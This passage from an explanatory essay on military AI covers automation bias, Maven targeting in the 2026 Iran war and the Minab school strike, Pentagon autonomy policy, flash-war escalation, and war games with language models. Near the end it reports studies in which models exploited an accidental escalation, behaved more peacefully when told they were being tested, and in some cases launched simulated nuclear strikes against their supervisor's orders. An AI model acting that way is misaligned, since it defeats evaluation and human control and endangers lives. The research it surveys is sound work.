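The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that people are bad at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a human on the loop. Supervisors also get less practice at overruling a system as it becomes more reliable.

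### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by the data company Palantir, to find and prioritise targets in Iran. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and people are meant to confirm the labels. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or missiles that could attack a target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. According to CSIS, Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which can search documents and summarise patterns.

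With AI's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. A single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets by the 38th day. Ten teams would have had about 44 minutes for each of the roughly 12,000 later targets.

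These figures show the pace of the strikes, not how long people spent checking them. Planners can review a fixed target months before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list and that other reviewers normally look again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Time pressure is probably greatest for targets that software finds during the fighting, such as a truck that may soon drive away. The average also doesn't show how many people took part, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

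Critics still doubt that the reviews were adequate. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former American diplomat Steven Feldstein says operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London warned in an interview with MyJoyOnline that people who hand over their critical thinking to software come to rely on it.

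### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180.

A preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible for the strike on the school, according to officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019,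 but the military's systems did not share information and the note went unseen.

Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled target lists over many years. They say the base was a "deliberate target", selected in advance, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. O'Connor mentions reports that cite old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

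The accounts are partly compatible. People could have entered the base in a database years earlier, and Maven could then have placed it on a list for the first day without anyone rechecking the entry. In that case AI would have helped carry through an error it did not cause. The evidence that the data was outdated is much stronger than the evidence that Maven listed the base without a recheck.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively, but not to draw up target lists. But The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human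 makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. If Anthropic does not know, outsiders have little chance of finding out without the military's records.

The Pentagon has not released those records, and its findings were still secret in late November. It opened a formal investigation in March, and in May the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end". Members of Congress were still asking for the results on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. AP (2026) reports that President Trump told reporters around that time, "I don't think it was us," and that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

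Minab is therefore weak evidence that speed removed people from the decision. The military had years to correct its data, and lawyers could have removed the school from the list. The reviewers lacked information that was easy to find. The school had its own website, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Even 14 minutes would have been enough to find the website if anyone had looked. The number of targets may explain why nobody looked, but only the unpublished findings could settle that. Responsibility has failed so far, since nobody has publicly answered for the strike.

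### Human error and the time that software can save

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

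The *Vincennes* crew misread correct information from their computer, so taking people out would have helped. It might have changed nothing in the first Patriot case, where the crew believed a computer that was wrong. Together, the cases favour using both people and software, provided that they do not make the same mistakes. If software misses 10 percent of wrongly chosen targets and a reviewer independently misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. If the reviewer simply accepts the software's output, 10 percent still get through.

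Software can also give people more time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI cut the time to send threat warnings to some American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes earlier can fly around it instead of deciding in a hurry whether to attack it. In Minab, a program that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the walls. Albergotti reports that the military had such tools, but that reviewers normally used them only after noticing something odd.

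Whether AI improves human judgment thus depends heavily on what militaries ask it to do. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

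### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy uses this deliberately flexible wording instead of the phrase "meaningful human control". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the task and the setting, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A commander could exercise it by deciding where and when to release an autonomous weapon.

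The directive requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and give operators controls they can readily understand. If an autonomous weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks.

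Of the four conditions, the directive addresses information best and time worst, and it sets no minimum for time. It also leaves a large gap because it governs weapons. Its special review does not cover how Maven proposes targets, because Maven is not a weapon. Nor does the review cover a Tomahawk aimed at coordinates that officers chose, because that is not an autonomous weapon, regardless of how the officers chose the coordinates.

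In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over limits on autonomy. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop earlier terms that ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. Such terms matter partly because the directive is only internal policy. No American law requires a human in the loop for conventional weapons, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress, but it could not rewrite a contract by itself.

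The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in July, when Just Security argued that its definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not by itself change the directive. The Pentagon may be able to loosen control without revising the directive's central phrase, since it decides which levels of human judgment are "appropriate".

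## Unintended escalation between opposing automated systems

The fourth claim in the argument is that automated weapons on opposing sides will trigger each other in ways that nobody chose. The terms "accident", "unintended escalation" and "flash war" describe different failures, though writers often use them loosely for this danger.

An accident, in which a system does something its own side did not want, can happen without an enemy. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes before engineers could stop it. AI and Faith puts the net loss at $460 million, more than the firm's total assets that morning. Scharre uses the case as a warning about autonomous weapons. In a military example from 2003, a Patriot system fired on an American jet without an order.

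Unintended escalation happens when someone orders a limited act that crosses a line the other side cares about, and the conflict grows beyond what anyone planned. The strategist Richard Smoke called such lines "salient limits", boundaries that both sides recognise without having agreed on them. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences near Damascus. The exchange ended only after Russia intervened, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication. People ordered the main steps, but The Forge argues that Iran would probably not have risked a crewed aircraft.

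A flash war is fighting that opposing automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. Nobody has documented one. Better testing can prevent many accidents, and clearer warnings can prevent some misjudged orders, but a flash war could grow even if most of the software on both sides worked as intended.

### From a glint to two governments

The hypothetical crisis in the strait, where two drone swarms circle close to each other, shows how this could happen. Altmann and Sauer argue that software controlling swarms this close together would have to react within a split second, and that a sudden movement by the other swarm, a simple malfunction or sun glint could set it off. The table follows one such clash between countries A and B, with rough, invented times.

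| Time | What happens | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before | Commanders send the swarms close together and let the software answer an attack by itself | Keep the swarms apart, or require approval to fire |
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a wave, and A's software classifies it as a rocket launch | Very little, unless someone is watching that camera |
| 1 second | A's drones fire | Refuse approval, if A's software has to ask for it |
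| 3 seconds | B's software detects the attack and fires back | Refuse approval, at the risk of losing B's swarm |
| 1 minute | The swarms have largely destroyed each other, and stray drones approach the ships, whose automatic guns open fire | Switch the guns to manual control, or recall the remaining drones if the radio links still work |
| 5 minutes | Both admirals know there has been a battle, but not why | Hold the ships' fire and contact the other side |
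| 30 minutes | Both governments receive incomplete reports | Decline to retaliate |

This battle resulted from a single mistake, A's software misreading the glint. B's software correctly detected an attack, and the ships' guns correctly detected approaching drones, so more accurate sensors on B's side would not have changed the outcome.

People have the most control before the swarms meet and after the shooting has slowed. But beforehand, commanders have to turn a loose instruction into a rule that software can follow. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an officer can order people to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He thinks AI systems might come to understand the consequences as people do, but would not yet count on it.

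### What happened in the markets

Altmann and Sauer answer the charge that this is speculation by pointing to markets, where programs already interact in ways their owners did not intend. In April 2011 two online booksellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for millions of dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen explains why in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have to buy it from the rival if anyone ordered it.

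Each rule was sensible against a seller with a fixed price, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, every day. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 and fell to $106.23 the next day, apparently because someone noticed.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons that return fire. Suppose A's software fires 0.8 shots for every shot it receives, and B's fires 1.5. Each full round multiplies the number of shots by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the exchange grows even though A's software returns fewer shots than it receives. If B's software fired only 1.2 shots for each one received, the product would be 0.96 and the exchange would die out. Unlike a book price, a growing exchange would have to stop when the drones ran out of ammunition, unless other weapons started firing.

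The booksellers' prices rose for weeks because nobody was watching, whereas the many people watching the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 had too little time to react. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. The regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, compared this to a game of "hot potato". The extra trading raised the volume, which in turn raised the first program's target selling rate.

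According to Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Dow Jones index lost a further 573 points, or about 5.5 percent, in five minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, though traders could still enter or cancel orders. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 they had almost recovered.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares trading on the day of the crash with the three days before. It finds that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern when prices fell, so the crash could happen without their programs malfunctioning. It required a very large sale, which people had decided to make, when investors were already nervous. A political crisis could similarly make ordinary military software dangerous.

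After the May 6 flash crash, regulators extended circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp price move, to individual shares. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes a trigger of 10 percent within five minutes. The five-second pause in futures trading during the crash had worked because all trading in that contract went through one exchange, which could stop every trader at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that rival states have no authority above them that could do the same. State A could program its drones to stop firing after a certain number of losses, but if state B's drones kept firing, A would lose the rest. Exchanges also cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

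The market cases show that programs can each work properly and still together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But these cases are poor evidence of how often this would happen between armed forces, because trading programs deal with each other constantly, while the weapons of two countries at peace almost never exchange fire.

### Why rivals cannot test their systems together

A military would need the enemy's software to know how its own drones will behave against the enemy's. No government will hand that over, because it would show a rival how to deceive or defeat its weapons. Engineers can test against an imitation of the enemy's software, but the results are only as accurate as the imitation. Watching the enemy's patrols in peacetime helps a little, though the enemy may keep its wartime settings hidden until it needs them.

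Even a stolen copy of the opponent's software would soon be out of date. If each side updated its software once a month, the combination of the two systems would change about 24 times a year. The American digital-rights group EFF considers such interactions the greatest risk of military AI and calls them "impossible to model". But a military does not need to predict every interaction if it can limit the worst outcome, for example by capping the number of shots its drones may fire before a person has to approve more. The cap would not protect the drones, but it would limit that side's contribution to a runaway exchange of fire.

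In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that belief in an AI arms race could also lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. The Pentagon's current leadership has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", according to ARI, which argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

### How rare errors add up

Weapons that almost never make a mistake may still make one during a long crisis. Suppose that rival drones meet 1,000 times a day and that a drone wrongly attacks in one encounter out of 100,000. A 60-day crisis would contain 60,000 encounters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99999^60,000, or about 45 percent.

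These rates are invented, but they show how reliable the weapons would have to be. To reduce the chance of a wrongful attack over the whole crisis to 1 percent, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 6 million encounters. To be 95 percent confident that the weapons had reached that rate, engineers would need roughly 18 million test encounters without an error, and they would be testing against an imitation of the enemy.

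Errors are unlikely to be independent, because drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, such as a low sun over a calm sea. Suppose the average stays at 0.6 wrongful attacks per crisis, but they come in bursts of 100. The chance of any wrongful attack then falls from 45 percent to about 0.6 percent. But when a burst happens, 100 drones attack at once, which looks much more like a government order than a malfunction.

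Bursts of 100 wrongful attacks are more dangerous overall than independent errors only if each burst is more than 100 times as likely to start a war as a single attack. If a single wrongful attack leads to war once in 1,000 times and a burst leads to war half the time, the chance of war during the crisis is about 0.06 percent with independent errors and 0.3 percent with bursts. Enemies or third parties could also cause a burst deliberately. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Scharre lists enemy hacking and manipulation among the ways large numbers of weapons could turn on friendly forces.

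The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, but a single deadly mistake does not usually start a war. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran's leaders treated the attack as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre". The Forge presents the incident as an example of escalation, but the incident is better evidence that governments misread mistakes than that they go to war over them. Iran did not start a wider war with the United States, and within three weeks it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

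### "When Speed Kills" and the limits on speed

Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examines how faster operations and weaker human control might affect deterrence, crises and escalation during a war. Horowitz argues cautiously and stresses how little anyone knows about what autonomous weapons will be able to do or how rivals will program them.

According to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argued that the speed of automated weapons could reward a first strike, but that leaders might hold back because they doubt their own weapons and cannot predict how the enemy's will respond. In peacetime, fear of a rival's progress could lead to an arms race if it outweighs officers' reluctance to use unproven systems. Horowitz thought this unlikely in the short term but was less sure about the long term.

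Doubt about the weapons could dissuade a leader from ordering a surprise attack, or an admiral from sending a swarm close to the enemy's. It would not stop two swarms that were already exchanging fire, because their software does not take that doubt into account. The uncertainty Horowitz points to is therefore more likely to prevent deliberate attacks than flash wars, unless it keeps the swarms apart.

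Distance also limits how far a flash war could spread. A battle over a strait could end within a minute, but an invasion would take longer because forces have to travel. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in nine seconds but needs half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes over an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a ship at 30 knots takes about 18 hours to travel the same distance. Faster software cannot shorten these journeys. Machines could act before people can respond mainly when the weapons are already close together, or when they take effect almost instantly, as lasers and cyberattacks do.

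Leaders can use the time before a response to decide against it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. The Forge reports that President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then called it off less than an hour before it was due, partly because of concerns about escalation. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. Nobody had died, which made restraint easier, and war games suggest that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. Officers can also disbelieve a machine's warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a Soviet system falsely reported American nuclear missiles.

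Horowitz argues that militaries also want weapons they can control. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that militaries have a motive to keep people involved when weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone can react. Scharre notes that militaries have not widely used the automatic modes on their air and missile defences in conflict. The conditions for a large flash war may also be a long way off. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre discussed Chinese military academics' idea of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In the later 80,000 Hours interview, he thought that reaching it might take several decades.

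Grauer reports that the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied the new nuclear, precision and command technologies of the Cold War and found that they rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves. More often, they sped up pressures that came from political and military choices. This is good evidence against blaming technology alone for escalation, but it is less informative about weapons that fire at each other without an order, since the Cold War offers little experience of them.

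### When a local clash looks like the start of a war

These objections make it unlikely that machines could fight an entire war before anyone noticed. But a flash war could still lead to a larger one if a government mistook a short clash between machines for the start of a planned attack and decided to retaliate.

The risk of this mistake depends on how reliable a government thinks its rival's weapons are. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A will launch a major attack this week, and a 40 percent chance that such an attack would begin with an assault on B's swarm. The only other possible cause of a clash is a software error. If errors occur once in 100,000 encounters, the chance of one in any week is about 7 percent. If A's drones then attack, B should put the chance that a major attack has begun at about 6 percent.

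Now suppose B believes that A's software has only a 0.1 percent chance of an error each week. The same clash should then raise B's estimate of the danger to about 80 percent. In the earlier calculation of the value of striking first, a government facing the newer weapons did better to attack once the danger passed about 17 percent, so B would hold back in the first case and strike in the second. More reliable weapons make fewer mistakes, but each mistake looks more deliberate. If B overestimates how reliable A's weapons are, it faces frequent errors and mistakes them for deliberate acts.

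B would also have less time to decide than the distances suggest. Its swarm may be gone, which leaves its ships more exposed, and A's ships may be close enough to fire on them within minutes. Horowitz warns that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they have made a reasoned decision, and that time pressure pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgments. AI could give B more time by detecting real launches sooner, but it could do less to establish whether anyone in A's government had ordered the first shot.

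A could tell B that the attack was an error, but a government that had planned the attack would also have reason to say that. A could be more convincing by pulling its ships back, because a deliberate attacker that did this would lose much of the advantage of surprise. But a ship travelling at 30 knots covers less than five kilometres in five minutes, so B might have to decide how to respond before the withdrawal made much difference.

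## What war games, simulations and recent crises show

No government has yet had to decide whether a clash between two drone swarms was a software error or the start of a war, so researchers have studied such decisions in war games, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. More recently, they have given the same roles to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can check the results of both against a few real crises involving drones.

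### A game between people and machines

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which draws on a war game involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This gives some support to the claim that opposing systems will interact in ways nobody chose. But the game was exploratory, and the published findings do not compare its players with similar players who had slower weapons. In any such game, the organisers must also decide how the imaginary machines behave, so a fast exchange of fire may partly reflect the organisers' expectations.

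The players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve. Commanders who let weapons fire by themselves give up some of their ability to back down, which can make a threat more convincing. They therefore have a reason to give up control even when they have plenty of time to decide. This tactic may work less well outside a game, because a rival cannot see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it.

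RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, when a government pulls its ships back to show that an attack was an error, its rival's software might not recognize the signal.

### When the lost aircraft has no crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals into similar crises and varied whether the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft or a drone. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. The drones in these games were shot down rather than used to attack, and people decided every response, so the games cannot show what happens when software returns fire. The players also did not face real voters demanding revenge.

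The American response followed the same pattern when Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone in June 2019. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike on three Iranian sites because a general had predicted 150 deaths, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

Iran may also have distinguished between aircraft with and without a crew before it fired. A commander in the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force that shot down the drone, said that an American patrol plane with about 35 people on board had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. Both men had reasons to present themselves as restrained. But if their accounts are right, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate.

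Six months later, in December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia in response. After the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. This is only a rough comparison, because tension had grown over those six months and the contractor's death alone does not explain the harsher response.

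The 2019 shootdown also provides little evidence about fighting at machine speed, because American leaders had most of a day to consider their response and only one aircraft had been lost.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan used drones on a much larger scale. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two air forces fought that night, and India later admitted losing aircraft.

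Both countries then sent drones across the border. India used Harops, Israeli loitering munitions related to the Harpy, and said it had hit air defences, including some at Lahore. India also said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, probably to test India's defences. On 10 May the two nuclear-armed states attacked each other's military bases, and that afternoon they agreed to stop, after four days of fighting.

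The conflict stopped despite the use of drones. Drones may even have helped end it by giving each government a way to retaliate without risking pilots. But the attacks on bases came after the drone attacks, so drones did not replace more dangerous weapons. They could also have made the later strikes easier by revealing or destroying air defences. Nobody can tell from this conflict alone whether it would have been shorter without drones.

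The fighting was not a test of a flash war either. The Harop normally lets an operator choose a target and call off the attack, and there is little public evidence that drones on either side chose their own targets. Senior officers also had time to speak by telephone before the ceasefire, which they would not have had if software had been returning fire within seconds.

### The first experiments with language models

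War games used computers long before chatbots existed. According to *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the US military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. All five models escalated in some way, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions by citing deterrence or the benefits of striking first. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

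The policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* adds that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The result suggests that further training could reduce escalation, but only one model without this training was tested, which is a small sample.

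Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a crisis much like the one in the strait. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The 107 human players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government, and played in 21 teams. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then learned that it had malfunctioned and killed militia members.

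The experts' choices depended on whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. This is mildly encouraging about accidents, because it suggests a government can calm its rival by holding back after the first deaths. The weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training made no clear difference, although with only 21 teams the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. But in the first round, both models were more likely than the experts to escalate, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to let the weapon fire automatically. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last.

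The models were poor substitutes for a team of advisers. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions called for debate. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to what they did. Both models are now old, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline for judging later models.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

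In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides declared their intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

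In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. That figure probably overstates actual use, because it also counts two higher options that only threaten an attack on cities. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* (2026) reports about 75 percent, which may be the rate per player rather than per game, since the three models' individual rates average 76 percent.

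Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, through a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident could tell it was one, and some models tried to benefit from this. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that impression. A government whose swarm had fired by mistake might also be tempted to use the mistake as a threat instead of admitting it.

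In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude treated the intelligence about an imminent attack as doubtful and began by returning its forces to their original positions. The scenario tested how models respond when told that striking first is an advantage, not whether AI weapons would create that advantage.

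GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over minerals, it wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring probably contributed too. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A model that made concessions was therefore likely to lose, and escalation hurt no real people.

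Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and Andrew Reddie, a war-gaming expert, suggest another cause in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). They argue that models learn from a literature that contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe them. Models trained on public documents learn from these threats but not from the private doubts behind them.

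### Why other tests give different answers

A larger test found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

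GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so newer models alone cannot explain the difference. Some of it comes from what the researchers counted, because a low rate of nuclear use per decision can produce a high rate per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47 percent of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

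Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers but not in others. Models chose one of these two nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Real differences in nuclear policy might justify some of that gap.

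The test did not compare the models with human experts, and its fixed answer choices left out options such as negotiating with conditions. It therefore measures how consistent the models are, but not whether their advice is better or worse than a person's.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. It fell to 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and all 20 models became less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of winning influenced 17 of the models more than any other factor, including civilian deaths.

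Models that recognise a safety test might therefore act more peacefully in it than they would in use. But a model that recognises that a game is fictional might instead escalate more freely, because nobody can get hurt. Chupilkin's experiment used a very direct cue, so it cannot show how much a subtler one would affect a model's behaviour.

Users may be able to reduce escalation by language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions that require no technical skill substantially reduced the escalation found in earlier research. But Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of 12 more recent models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, so newer models are not reliably safer.

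### From playing a president to advising one

Language models are much more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models were already shaping discussions among human strategists. People can reject a model's advice, whereas in Payne's games the model's choice took effect at once.

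People are a weaker safeguard if they trust the software too much, as the experiments on automation bias suggest some would. Inconsistent answers are another problem. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five offices each ask independently, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will receive it. An official who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the software recommends one.

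Military software may behave differently from the models in these experiments because it has its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. The most useful experiment would therefore give similar teams of officials the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and compare their decisions.

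### Striking first, losing control and unintended escalation

These studies offer little direct support for the claim that AI weapons reward striking first. In Payne's games between different models, the side designated as the aggressor won 10 out of 18, but if each side had an even chance, it would win at least that many about 41 percent of the time. Being the designated aggressor was also not the same as launching a surprise attack. In the real crises of 2019 and 2025, there is no sign that either side attacked because it feared losing its drones. The case for a first-strike advantage still depends mainly on the older theories and Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers.

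The RAND game suggests that people may give up human control by choice as well as for lack of time. The experts in the Taiwan game were less willing than GPT-3.5 to let a weapon fire automatically, and people kept control of the main decisions in both real crises. None of these cases tested what people would do if waiting for approval meant losing a battle.

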